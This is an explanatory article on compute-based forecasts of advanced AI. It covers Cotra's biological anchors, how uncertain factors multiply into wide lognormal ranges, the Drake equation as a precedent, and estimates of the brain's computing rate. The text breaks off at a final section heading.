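# Multiplying uncertain factors in estimates of the compute needed for advanced AI

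## What a compute-based forecast of advanced AI estimates

A compute-based forecast of advanced AI estimates the first year in which a developer could afford the computation needed to train an AI system with a specified ability. To find that year, forecasters estimate how much computation the training would take and compare it with projections of how much a developer will be able to buy in each coming year.

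Past prices and budgets provide some data for the second part. There is much less data for the first part, because it concerns a system that nobody had built when the forecasters made their estimates. The researcher Ajeya Cotra circulated the best-known forecast of this kind in 2020. It based its estimates on the human brain and its evolution, and its lowest and highest central estimates differ by a factor of about ten trillion.

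### Training compute and its units

A developer trains an AI model by having it attempt a task repeatedly and correcting it. Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, gives the example of voice recognition, in which the model guesses the words in a recording and the training procedure then supplies the right answer, millions of times over. Each try takes more computation if the model is larger or the task takes longer to attempt, so the total depends mostly on the size of the model and the type of task.

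Forecasters measure compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of operations a chip (or, in some estimates, a brain) performs each second. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^7 seconds, a little under four months, perform 10^26 FLOP in total. With numbers this large, the exponent matters most, so forecasters use orders of magnitude (OOM). One OOM is a factor of ten, and three OOM are a factor of 1,000.

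For scale, Elon Musk's company xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, the largest known training run. That figure comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models. Epoch AI also finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Developers usually keep the real numbers secret, so many such figures are outside estimates. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI infers a language model's training compute from its benchmark scores.

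In a rare disclosure on December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). The statement leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, in a reply on the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), read it as consistent with more compute for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. A reasonable reference point for late 2026 is therefore a frontier training run of around 10^26 FLOP, with the largest known run at several times that.

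### Requirement and supply

The compute requirement is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) needed to train a system with the stated ability. It is hard to interpret without a reference year, the year whose algorithms it assumes, because better algorithms reach the same performance with less computation. Cotra used 2020, asking how much compute the training would take with that year's architectures and algorithms, according to Epoch AI's 2022 summary of her report.

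On the supply side stand three quantities: what a developer will spend on one training run, how many FLOP a dollar buys, and how much more efficient algorithms have become since the reference year. Spending times FLOP per dollar gives the physical size of the run. Multiplying that by the algorithmic gain gives its effective compute, which is the FLOP a developer would have needed in the reference year to get the same result. Advanced AI becomes trainable in the first year in which

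spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain ≥ compute requirement.

Suppose, in round numbers, that advanced AI requires 10^30 FLOP with year-0 algorithms. In year 0, a developer spends $100 million on a training run, a dollar buys 10^17 FLOP, and the algorithmic gain is 1 by definition. Spending and algorithmic efficiency each grow tenfold every five years, and FLOP per dollar grows tenfold every ten years.

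| Year | Spending on one run | FLOP per dollar | Physical FLOP | Algorithmic gain | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 10^17 | 10^25 | 1 | 10^25 |
| 5 | $1 billion | 3 × 10^17 | 3 × 10^26 | 10 | 3 × 10^27 |
| 10 | $10 billion | 10^18 | 10^28 | 100 | 10^30 |

Supply meets the requirement in year 10. The run in that year uses only 10^28 FLOP of physical compute, and better algorithms make up the remaining factor of 100. The calculation is easier in orders of magnitude (OOM) because multiplication becomes addition. Supply starts 5 OOM short and gains half an OOM a year.

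Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) estimates that physical training compute grows about 3.5 times a year. It gets this figure by multiplying growth in spending, about 2.6 times a year, by growth in FLOP per dollar, about 1.35 times a year. Epoch AI's figure is higher, at five times a year. Over ten years, the difference would compound to about 1.5 orders of magnitude. Neither figure includes gains from better algorithms.

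The third factor, algorithmic progress, once seemed minor. Epoch AI's 2022 summary gave several reasons for treating compute as the bottleneck. Training compute had grown by a factor of ten billion since 2010, while algorithmic efficiency, measured in image recognition, had grown only by a factor of 44 since 2012. Many successful algorithms were also decades old and had become competitive only when researchers had more computing power. In 2026, according to IT之家, McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, and he expected progress to speed up further as AI does more of the algorithm research, even if training runs do not grow much.

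Nesov gives an example in a comment in the same forum thread. If Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and methods that arrived later in 2026 give about a threefold gain, then a developer using those methods could train a model of the same level with 10^26 FLOP. Both inputs are guesses, but the example shows how effective compute works, because the two runs count as equal even though one uses three times as many physical FLOP.

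Cotra capped spending on one training run at 1% of the GDP of the largest country and assumed that computing prices would level off after improving by 6 orders of magnitude. The supply curve therefore need not rise forever, and a high enough compute requirement could remain unaffordable all century. Her model gave a probability of about 22% that transformative AI does not arrive before 2100.

Being able to afford the training run does not guarantee that advanced AI will arrive. Karnofsky points out that a developer also has to hire researchers, run experiments and find a way to give the model a huge number of tries at the task that matters, which could turn out to be prohibitively hard. Advanced AI could also arrive earlier than forecast, because someone may find a cheaper route than the brute-force one of training a single enormous model. Epoch AI therefore suggested reading the result as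 a "soft upper bound" on the arrival date. Cotra thought her model overstates the chance of advanced AI in the near term, when obstacles such as regulation could intervene, and understates it in the long term, by which time researchers will probably have found paths other than scaling up the algorithms of 2020.

### Cotra's report and its successors

Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg forecast when advanced AI would arrive long before Cotra did. They based their dates on estimates of the brain's operations per second, whereas Cotra estimated the total computation needed to train such a system.

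Cotra's draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), is now a historical document, but it set the pattern for this kind of forecast. It estimated when an AI project might be able to obtain the computation required to train a "transformative model". Cotra based her estimates of that requirement on six biological anchors, which are quantities from biology used as starting points. The lifetime anchor is the computation a human brain performs from birth to age 32. The evolution anchor is the computation that nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. The genome anchor assumes a model that does as much computation per second of experience as the brain and has as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the human genome has bytes. The short-horizon, medium-horizon and long-horizon neural network anchors also start from the brain's processing power, but derive the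 number of parameters from the ratio of parameters to computation in existing neural networks. These three differ in effective horizon length, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model improved its performance. Cotra gave each anchor a weight, reserved 10% for the possibility that all six are far too low, and combined the result with her projections of how much computation would be available. The resulting median was about 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

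Later forecasts kept the structure of Cotra's but changed the inputs. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE set the compute requirement as Cotra did and added the effect of AI that speeds up AI research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) derives the requirement from the trend in how long a coding task AI systems can complete, rather than from comparisons with the brain. In most simulations with that model, more than half of the progress toward advanced AI comes from software.

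### What "advanced AI" means in these models

Forecasts differ in the AI ability they consider, but Cotra and Karnofsky both define it by its consequences. Cotra defines a transformative model as a single AI model that would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did if many copies of it were run. Karnofsky uses "transformative AI" for AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, and has in mind systems that can automate essentially all the human work involved in speeding up science and technology.

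Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually refers to what a system can do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines it as systems that match or surpass people at most economically valuable work across many fields. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* distinguishes more levels of capability. Its Automated Coder can replace the whole coding staff of an AI project. A later milestone, Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI, is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is well beyond that. The same work lists Cotra's result as a prediction of AGI, although her question was about a transformative model.

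Forecast dates for different definitions of advanced AI are not directly comparable and can be decades apart. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor, which also requires the economy to put the machines to use. Even for the same definition, the way the survey framed its questions could move the answers by ten to fifteen years.

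The exact definition of transformative AI matters less in Cotra's model than one might expect. The 2022 Epoch AI summary suggests that she would probably have used the same anchors under a somewhat different definition. If so, her requirement is best read as the compute needed to train something roughly as capable as a human brain, and the comparison to the Industrial Revolution as a description of what would follow.

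### Reading a range of 13 orders of magnitude

Forecasters express their uncertainty about the compute requirement as a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to each range of values. The distribution needs to be drawn on a logarithmic axis, where equal factors take up equal space, so the step from 10^28 to 10^29 FLOP is as long as the step from 10^40 to 10^41. On a linear axis from zero to 10^41 FLOP, everything below 10^40 would sit in the first tenth, and 10^28 would be indistinguishable from zero.

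The medians of Cotra's lowest and highest anchors, lifetime and evolution, are about 10^28 and 10^41 FLOP. They differ by a factor of 10^13, or 13 OOM. Their midpoint on a logarithmic axis is 10^34.5, or about 3 × 10^34 FLOP. Their ordinary average is 5 × 10^40 FLOP, which would hardly change if the lower median were a million times larger.

The medians of the two anchors are thirteen orders of magnitude apart. Each anchor is itself uncertain, so the whole distribution extends further at both ends, but most of its weight lies between the two medians.

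This range assumes the algorithms of 2020, so comparing a current training run with it requires accounting for algorithmic progress since then. Without that adjustment, Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP is 1.3 OOM below the lower figure and 14.3 OOM below the higher one. If algorithms had become, for example, 100 times more efficient since 2020, the same run would count as 5 × 10^28 FLOP of effective compute. That would exceed the lifetime anchor's median but still be more than 12 OOM below the evolution anchor's.

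If supply grew by half an OOM a year, as in the example above, it would take 26 years to get from the lower anchor to the higher one. This raises the questions of where such a wide range comes from, how much of it Cotra derived from evidence rather than chose, and how it affects the forecast dates.

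## Why a product of uncertain factors has a wide, roughly lognormal distribution

Much of the width comes from multiplication. A forecaster who estimates the compute requirement as a product must guess each factor, and any guess could be off by a factor of ten or more. These errors multiply, so the product is more uncertain than any single factor. The errors also partly cancel, because one factor may turn out higher than expected and another lower, so the product's range is narrower than the range from the product of all the low estimates to the product of all the high ones.

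### Adding logarithms

Write the requirement C as a product of n factors, X₁ to Xₙ. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log C = log X₁ + log X₂ + … + log Xₙ

The spread of a factor is the standard deviation of its base-10 logarithm, in OOM. The square of the spread is the variance. If the factors are independent, so that learning one would say nothing about the others, the variances add:

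s² = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

When independent factors are multiplied, the variances of their logarithms add. Suppose the logarithms of two factors deviate from their averages by a and b. The squared deviation of their sum is a² + 2ab + b². If the factors are independent, 2ab averages to zero, leaving only the two variances. If they are correlated, the middle term remains. Raising a factor to a power multiplies its spread by the size of the exponent. Nine independent factors with a spread of 1 order of magnitude each therefore give a total spread of 3 orders of magnitude, since the square root of nine is three.

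The same sum determines the distribution's shape. If the logarithm of every factor follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), then so does log C, and C is exactly lognormal even with only two factors. If the factors have other distributions, C can still be approximately lognormal, because the central limit theorem implies that the sum of many independent quantities tends toward a normal distribution, whatever their individual distributions.

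Druzdzel (2013), in *Some Properties of Joint Probability Distributions*, applies this argument to a different product, the probability that a model with many uncertain variables is in one particular state. He uses Liapounov's version of the theorem, which allows every factor a different distribution. This version requires that the sum of the terms' average cubed absolute deviations, divided by the total variance raised to the power 3/2, shrink to zero as the number of factors grows. This condition rules out a single factor that keeps dominating the sum. Druzdzel considers the approximation good even for a small number of variables, and notes that the resulting lognormal distributions tend to cover many orders of magnitude.

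### A worked example

Suppose the median estimates are that training a system takes 10^12 tries at a task, that each try lasts 1,000 seconds, and that the model performs 10^15 FLOP per second. Multiplying these medians gives 10^30 FLOP. Suppose also that the three factors are independent and lognormal, with spreads of 1.5, 2 and 1 OOM.

| Factor | Median | Spread (OOM) | Variance | Share of variance | Total spread without this factor's uncertainty (OOM) |
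|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per second | 10^15 | 1 | 1 | 14% | 2.50 |
| Number of tries | 10^12 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 31% | 2.24 |
| Seconds per try | 10^3 | 2 | 4 | 55% | 1.80 |
| Product | 10^30 | 2.69 | 7.25 | 100% | |

In a normal distribution, 90% of the probability lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle. Here, 1.645 standard deviations is 4.4 OOM, so the 90% range runs from about 10^25.6 to 10^34.4 FLOP and is 8.9 OOM wide.

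Multiplying the three 5% bounds together for the low end and the three 95% bounds for the high end, without using the variances, gives a range of 14.8 OOM, which is far too wide for a 90% range. All three factors fall below their 5% bounds at once in only one case in 8,000. The product can also come out that low or that high in other ways, but the range still contains about 99.4% of the probability.

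The last column shows where research would help most. Measuring the FLOP per second exactly would cut the total spread only from 2.69 to 2.5 OOM. Halving the spread of the seconds per try, the longest-tailed factor, would cut it to 2.06 OOM, even though that factor would still be as uncertain as the FLOP per second is now. Variance is the square of the spread, so a factor with twice the spread of another contributes four times as much variance.

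### Running a Monte Carlo simulation

Forecasters seldom do this by formula, because real models have factors of awkward shapes. They use Monte Carlo simulation instead. JCGM (2008), the international committee that publishes guides on measurement uncertainty, describes a standard procedure. For the example above it would go as follows:

1. Assign a probability distribution to each factor, or a joint distribution to any factors that are not independent.
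2. Choose the number of trials, say 100,000.
3. In each trial, draw one value of every factor at random. The first trial might produce 10^15.6 FLOP per second, 10^10.9 tries and 10^5.1 seconds per try.
4. Multiply the values. The first trial gives 10^31.6 FLOP. A second trial, with 10^14.2, 10^12.7 and 10^1.3, gives 10^28.2.
5. Sort the 100,000 products from smallest to largest.
6. Read off the results. The product halfway up the list is the median, and the 5,000th and 95,000th mark the ends of the 90% range.

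The ends of the range would be close to 10^25.6 and 10^34.4 FLOP, as in the calculation by hand. The simulation would work just as well if the factors were not lognormal. More trials reduce the random noise in the answer but add no information about the factors. If the forecaster guessed the spread of a factor, the width of the output is still partly a guess.

### Why the mean misleads

The mean of a lognormal quantity with a spread of s OOM is 10^(1.15 s²) times its median, where 1.15 is half the natural logarithm of 10. The mean is about 14 times the median when the spread is 1 OOM, and more than 10 OOM above the median when the spread is 3 OOM. In the worked example, the mean requirement is about 10^38.3 FLOP, almost 4 OOM above the top of the 90% range.

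A forum comment, *One weird trick for estimating the expectation of Lognormally distributed random variables*, gives a smaller example. Someone who thinks a quantity lies between 1 and 100 might model it as lognormal with a median of 10 and a spread of 1 OOM. The mean of that distribution is 141, which is outside the range they started with.

The mean is so high because a few enormous outcomes outweigh all the others. In an exercise from *Random multiplicative processes*, a teaching page from Clark University, a number starts at 1 and repeatedly doubles or halves, with equal probability. After 20 steps the most likely result is still 1, but the mean is 1.25^20, or about 87. Most of that mean comes from runs with at least 16 doublings, which occur about once in 170 attempts.

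With wider spreads, a simulation cannot estimate the mean reliably. If the spread is 3 OOM, half of the mean comes from outcomes so extreme that they turn up about once in 400 billion draws. A run of 100,000 trials will almost certainly contain none of them, so its average will be far too low, although its median and 90% range will be accurate. For a distribution of compute requirements this wide, the median and percentiles are much more useful summaries than the mean.

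### The Drake equation as a precedent

Astronomers have been multiplying poorly known factors for decades. The Drake equation estimates the number of detectable civilizations in the Milky Way, N, as the product of seven factors: the rate of star formation, the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets per system, the fraction of those planets where life develops, the fraction of those where intelligence develops, the fraction of those where detectable technology develops, and the length of time a civilization stays detectable. Most users put in a single best guess for each factor.

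Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argued that this practice creates a false puzzle about why nobody has seen any sign of other civilizations if N is large. Their first, toy model multiplies nine independent factors to get the probability that intelligent life arises at a given star. Each factor is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Setting every factor to its midpoint, 0.1, gives one chance in a billion per star, or an expected 100 inhabited systems among 100 billion stars. The probability of an empty galaxy is then 3.7 × 10^-44. When Sandberg and colleagues drew the factors at random instead, the galaxy was empty 21.45% of the time. The mean number of inhabited systems is 100 in both calculations, but with random factors the median is about 9.

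Published estimates of N, the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy according to the Drake equation, ranged from 3 × 10^-4 to 10^8, and 64% of them were above 100. Sandberg and colleagues collected the published values of each factor in the equation, picked one at random for every factor, multiplied them, and repeated this many times. The resulting estimates had a mean of 53 million and a median of 100, and 30% were below 1, in which case humanity would probably be alone in the galaxy.

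A second version of the calculation replaced the published values with the paper's own distributions for the state of scientific knowledge. The mean of N was 27 million, which on its own would lead a reader to expect a crowded galaxy, but the median was 0.32. The probability that N is below 1 rose to 52%, and the probability that it is below 10^-10, low enough to leave humanity alone in the observable universe, was 38%.

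These results depend heavily on one factor, the fraction of habitable planets that develop life. Sandberg and colleagues used a lognormal distribution with a spread of 50 OOM for the underlying rate at which life begins. Their ranges for the other six factors give a combined spread of only 2.6 OOM, so the origin of life accounts for about 99% of the variance. They acknowledge that this factor alone can drive the result. When they set the other six to the most optimistic values in the literature, they still found a 41% probability that N is below 1.

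The obvious objection is that they largely chose the width that produces this answer. A fraction cannot exceed 1 but can be arbitrarily small, so more uncertainty about it mostly makes low values of N more likely. If life arose on every habitable planet, the lowest N that their other ranges allow would be 10^-5, so every outcome below 10^-10 comes from their distribution for the origin of life. If the fraction of planets with life were instead between 0.01 and 1, with equal probability for each order of magnitude, the probability that N is below 1 would drop from 52% to roughly 20%, and N could never fall below 10^-7.

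One argument for such a narrow range is that life appeared early in Earth's history, which might mean that it starts easily. Lineweaver and Davis made a statistical case for this in 2002. But *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (2008) traces their conclusion to the assumption that, before any evidence, every probability of life between 0 and 1 was equally likely. That assumption almost excludes very small probabilities. This weakens the case for a narrow range but does not establish a spread of 50 OOM. The simulation takes the width as an input, so it cannot show which width is right.

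### When the shape is not lognormal

The Drake equation also shows how the lognormal approximation can fail. Claudio Maccone derived the first statistical version of the equation in 2010, according to *A Stochastic Process Approach of the Drake Equation Parameters* (2011). *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (Kipping and Lewis, 2024) recounts his argument that the choice of factors is somewhat arbitrary and that one could always add more, such as the fraction of life forms that become multicellular. Maccone concluded that with enough independent factors, N must be lognormal.

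In the second simulation by Sandberg and colleagues, however, N was not lognormal. Its distribution looked like two overlapping bell curves on a logarithmic axis, because one factor, the fraction of planets with life, dominated the uncertainty, and seven factors were too few to smooth out its odd shape. That fraction was close to its ceiling of 1 roughly half the time, and otherwise could be almost any number of OOM lower. JCGM similarly warns measurement scientists that the usual shortcut of treating the result as normal may be invalid when one input dominates the uncertainty and is not itself normal.

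Kipping and Lewis have a different objection to the plain product: nothing in the Drake equation stops N from exceeding the number of stars. They therefore limit the number of places where a civilization can exist and write the occupied fraction as r/(1 + r), where r is the rate at which civilizations appear in an empty place divided by the rate at which they die out. If r is equally likely to have any order of magnitude over a very wide range, the occupied fraction is probably close to either 0 or 1. A compute requirement has no such ceiling, but a forecaster who imposes an upper limit on it can create a similar concentration of probability at the limit.

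The product of a few factors can be close to lognormal even when each factor has hard limits, except in the tails. A log-uniform factor is equally likely to fall in any OOM between two limits, and its standard deviation is the width of that range divided by the square root of 12, or about 3.46. A range of 6 OOM therefore has a standard deviation of 1.73 OOM. The product of three such independent factors has a standard deviation of 3 OOM, and its 90% range is 10.0 OOM wide, compared with 9.9 OOM for a lognormal with the same standard deviation. The product has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being more than 7.9 OOM above its median, while for the lognormal that point is 9.3 OOM above. The product can't be more than 9 OOM above its median.

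When factors are skewed on a log scale, it takes more of them for the product to look lognormal. In the toy model with nine factors between 0 and 0.2, each factor can be many times smaller than its midpoint but at most twice as large. As a result, the 90% range of the product still extends 2.5 orders of magnitude below the median but only 1.7 above it.

A forecaster may have decent evidence for the middle of a factor's range and almost none for values a thousand times higher, yet a lognormal distribution assigns those values a definite probability. According to the textbook chapter *Human judgment*, people tend to discount extreme cases when they judge a range, so their ranges are usually too narrow. Making them assign probabilities to extreme outcomes reduces this problem, but multiplying the factors does not. If every spread in the worked example should have been 1.5 times as large, the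 total spread should have been 4.0 OOM instead of 2.69.

### Whether splitting a quantity into factors helps

All this assumes that a forecaster does better by estimating the factors than by guessing the product directly. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) tested this in *Judgmental Decomposition*, using ten questions with known answers. They randomly assigned 280 people either to estimate each quantity directly or to estimate factors that multiply to give it. They measured accuracy by the error ratio, which is how many times too high or too low an estimate was.

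Splitting an estimate into factors improved accuracy for most of the large, unfamiliar quantities. Direct estimates of the number of car accidents per year in the United States were typically wrong by a factor of 93, and estimates built from factors by a factor of 1.9. For world wheat production, the error fell from a factor of 46 to a factor of 7. Of six quantities in the millions or billions, splitting made the estimate less accurate only for the circulation of *TV Guide*. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the typical gain as about 20-fold, but they subtract one error ratio from the other. Dividing them, which makes more sense for ratios, gives a median improvement of about fourfold.

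With small quantities, splitting an estimate into factors often made it less accurate. Direct estimates of annual immigration from Argentina to the United States (about 2,800 people) were off by a factor of 5, while estimates built from factors were off by a factor of 47. People disagreed about the factors as much as they did about the answer, and their errors were not independent. The middle half of the direct estimates covered 1 OOM, compared with 2.1 OOM for the factor-based estimates.

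MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that splitting an estimate into factors is worthwhile only when the quantity is extreme and uncertain, and the factors are easier to estimate than the whole. The errors in the factors should also not be strongly correlated, since two factors that are each 20% too high make the product 44% too high. A later review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, also warns that multiplication is especially sensitive to correlated errors.

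Splitting an estimate into factors did little to reduce overconfidence. People who estimated directly expected 39% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, but 11% were. Those who used factors expected 33%, but 9% were.

Splitting an estimate into parts has been studied less than its popularity would suggest. The forum post *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who found that few studies had compared split forecasts with a control group. They add that splitting can reduce accuracy when the parts are less familiar than the whole or when the extra judgments tire people out. Several of the positive results they cite come from splitting a time series into components such as trend and season, which is quite different from multiplying uncertain factors.

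A compute requirement is extreme and uncertain, which favors splitting it into factors. The largest answer in the experiment had ten digits, while 10^30 has 31, and few people have any intuition for numbers that large. It is less clear that the factors are easy to estimate. A forecaster can look for evidence on the brain's computing rate, but may have little more than a guess about how long a training task needs to be. The number of factors can also distort the width of the distribution. Dividing a factor with a spread of 2 OOM into four equal, independent parts should leave each part with a spread of 1 OOM. A forecaster who cautiously gives each part 2 OOM doubles the combined spread to 4 OOM without any new evidence.

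## The factors in Cotra's estimate and where their widths come from

For the neural network anchors, Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, calculated the compute requirement with a single formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second, which is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. In an example that Epoch AI quotes, a language model processes three or four words per subjective second. H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, so F × H is the computation spent on one data point. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of data points needed to train a model of that size.

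| Input | Median | Width | Spread (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain FLOP/s | 10^15 | 10^13 to 10^17 | 1.2 |
| Model's FLOP/s relative to the brain's | 10 | 3 OOM either side | 1.8 |
| FLOP per parameter per second | 30 | fixed | 0 |
| Data points for 10^12 parameters | 10^11.2 | lognormal | 1.5 |
| Exponent α | 0.8 | standard deviation 0.2 | 0.5 (at 3 × 10^14 parameters) |
| Horizon length, within one anchor | 32 seconds, 8.8 hours or 1 year | 3 OOM | 0.87 |

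The first two spreads are calculated by assuming that the range covers 90% of the probability. The first two rows together give F. The figures for data points and α come from a public reconstruction of the model.

### The brain's computing rate

The brain is the most researched factor. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts on behalf of Open Philanthropy, the funder where Cotra also worked. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough, given the right software, to perform any cognitive task the brain can. That amount may be more than the minimum, just as an existing bridge may contain more bricks than a bridge needs.

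Carlsmith gave most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to model the brain's signaling. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each receives a signal about 0.1 to 1 times a second. That makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. He allowed 1 to 100 FLOP to model each signal's effect, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

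He then checked whether the same budget would cover the brain's other work. Computing when a neuron fires takes 100 FLOP/s in the simplest models and a million in a detailed one, so the total for 10^11 neurons is also 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Learning would take at most about 100 FLOP per signal and possibly less than one. His best guess was that other mechanisms, such as chemicals that diffuse between cells, add little, because they are slower, less precise, rarer or less clearly relevant to the brain's performance.

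This agreement is weak confirmation, because Carlsmith warns that his low and high values are "neither principled nor fully independent". He began with 1 FLOP per signal and asked what an extra factor of 10 to 100 would cover. Better measurements could narrow the ranges for synapse count and firing rate, which contribute 1 OOM each. The other 2 OOM come from his judgment about how much biological detail matters.

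In Carlsmith (2020), *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a shorter account of the same work, three other methods give a much wider set of numbers:

| Method | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Scale up Hans Moravec's estimate for the retina | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Scale up neural networks that predict the retina's signals | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Scale up an image classifier to match the visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
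| Physical limit on the brain's energy budget | at most about 10^19 to 7 × 10^21 |
| Compare the brain's internal communication with a computer's | 10^14 or less, or 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

The image-classifier estimate shows how much guesswork these numbers involve. A good classifier uses about 10^9 FLOP per image, and people recognize around ten images a second, so matching that pace takes 10^10 FLOP/s. To scale this up to the whole brain, Carlsmith guessed what share of the visual cortex does comparable work and how much more computation the classifier would need to be as good as a person. He describes these inputs as "very made-up", and his middle guesses were 1% and a factor of 100.

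The energy limit comes from Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. It would be a firm upper bound if the brain worked like a standard computer, but the brain may perform operations that do not resemble FLOP.

The mechanistic range could also be too low. Updating every synapse each millisecond, instead of only when a signal arrives, would take 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s even at 1 FLOP per update. Scaling up from one neural network built to imitate a single neuron would give about 10^21 FLOP/s for the whole brain. But neurons are noisy and often redundant, so a model may not need to reproduce each one. Carlsmith found the arguments for lower numbers more convincing, though he also thought the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned that way.

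He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. Cotra centered her own estimate on 10^15.

These conclusions are consistent with a wide range of spreads. If the synapse count, firing rate and FLOP per signal were independent and log-uniform within their ranges, their product would have a spread of only 0.7 OOM. Treating 10^13 to 10^17 as a 90% range gives a spread of 1.2 OOM. A lognormal centered on 10^15 could have a spread of almost 4.7 OOM and still put less than 10% of its probability above 10^21.

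### From the brain to a model

Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need about ten times as many FLOP per subjective second as the brain, so F has a median of 10^16. She added the extra OOM because human-designed architectures in 2020 were probably less efficient than the brain's. She allowed about 3 OOM of uncertainty on either side, so the model could be a hundred times more efficient than the brain.

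A brief comparison of human technologies with their natural counterparts, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, gives some support for this assumption. The artificial versions tended to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy. Cotra treated the compute used to run a model as comparable to an artifact's energy use, and took a value at the favorable end of that range. She also checked the assumption against the models of 2020. It implied that they should be much less capable than mice and somewhat more capable than bees, which did not seem obviously wrong to her.

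The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn put the multiplier at -0.5 OOM, 1.5 OOM below Cotra's value. A transformative model would then need about a third of the brain's computing rate. The compute requirement would fall by more than 1.5 OOM, because the number of parameters also depends on F. A commenter on the 2020 draft suggested a wider distribution, with a standard deviation of 3 to 5 OOM, because the brain is much more interconnected than a typical neural network. Cotra replied that she had started from the total width she thought reasonable and divided it among the factors.

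Current models offer a rough comparison. Training a language model takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), and running it takes about 2. At 20 training tokens per parameter, a run of 10^26 FLOP can produce a model with about 9 × 10^11 parameters. At human reading speed, that model would use around 10^13 FLOP per subjective second, which is 3 OOM below the median for F and at the bottom edge of the range for the multiplier. If models of this size turned out to be transformative with better training, the anchor's central estimate of F would have been a thousand times too high.

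### The number of parameters

Cotra estimated the number of parameters from F. In typical neural networks, each parameter accounts for between 1 and 100 FLOP per forward pass, which is one run of the network from input to output. She then asked how many forward passes per second a model would need to work at human speed, and settled on 0.1 to 10. She had several comparisons to go on:

- A synapse in the brain receives a signal about 0.1 to 2 times a second.
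- People speak about 2.5 words a second and read about 4.
- Human reaction times of 100 to 250 milliseconds would call for 4 to 10 passes a second.

Multiplying the two ranges gives a ratio of 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model with an F of 10^16 would have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. The logarithmic midpoint of the ratio is 10, but Cotra thought higher values more likely, since researchers would try to use fewer parameters and so less training data. For simplicity, she set the ratio at about 30, which shifts the whole distribution for F down by 1.5 OOM and gives P a median of 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain.

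That simplification removed the ratio as a source of uncertainty, so all the uncertainty about P comes from F. If the ratio had been log-uniform across its 4 OOM, it would have had a spread of 1.15 OOM. Real architectures can fall well outside the usual ratio. For example, Cotra mentions GShard, a language model that uses only a small fraction of its parameters in each forward pass.

### The number of data points

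Larger models need more training data, and K and α describe how much more. If α is 1, a model with ten times as many parameters needs ten times as many data points. With Cotra's central value of 0.8, it needs about six times as many. She derived both terms from learning theory and from experiments on existing models. The experiments covered models with far fewer than 3 × 10^14 parameters, so the estimate depends on extrapolation.

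In the reconstruction of her model, α has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the starting point is a model with 10^12 parameters. Extrapolating from there to 3 × 10^14 parameters spans 2.5 OOM, so an error of 0.2 in α changes the answer by 0.5 OOM. The starting point is more uncertain, with a spread of 1.5 OOM.

Later evidence suggests larger data needs. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that developers get the most out of a compute budget by increasing data in proportion to model size, which means an α close to 1. It recommended about 21 trillion tokens for a model with a trillion parameters, more than 100 times the median in the reconstruction. Using this token count and exponent in the formula raises the median requirement by about 2.5 OOM, with roughly 2.1 OOM coming from the token count and the rest from the exponent.

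The Chinchilla study showed that a smaller model trained on more data can match a larger one with less compute, so the compute needed for a given performance fell. The formula's estimate rises because it fixes the number of parameters by comparison with the brain and then adds the extra data, not because advanced AI became harder to train.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, kept the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed and found that a simple power law relates training compute to the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks. This is more evidence that proportional scaling (α = 1) is a workable rule for language models. It does not show how many data points a model would need to learn a task that takes months.

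### The effective horizon length

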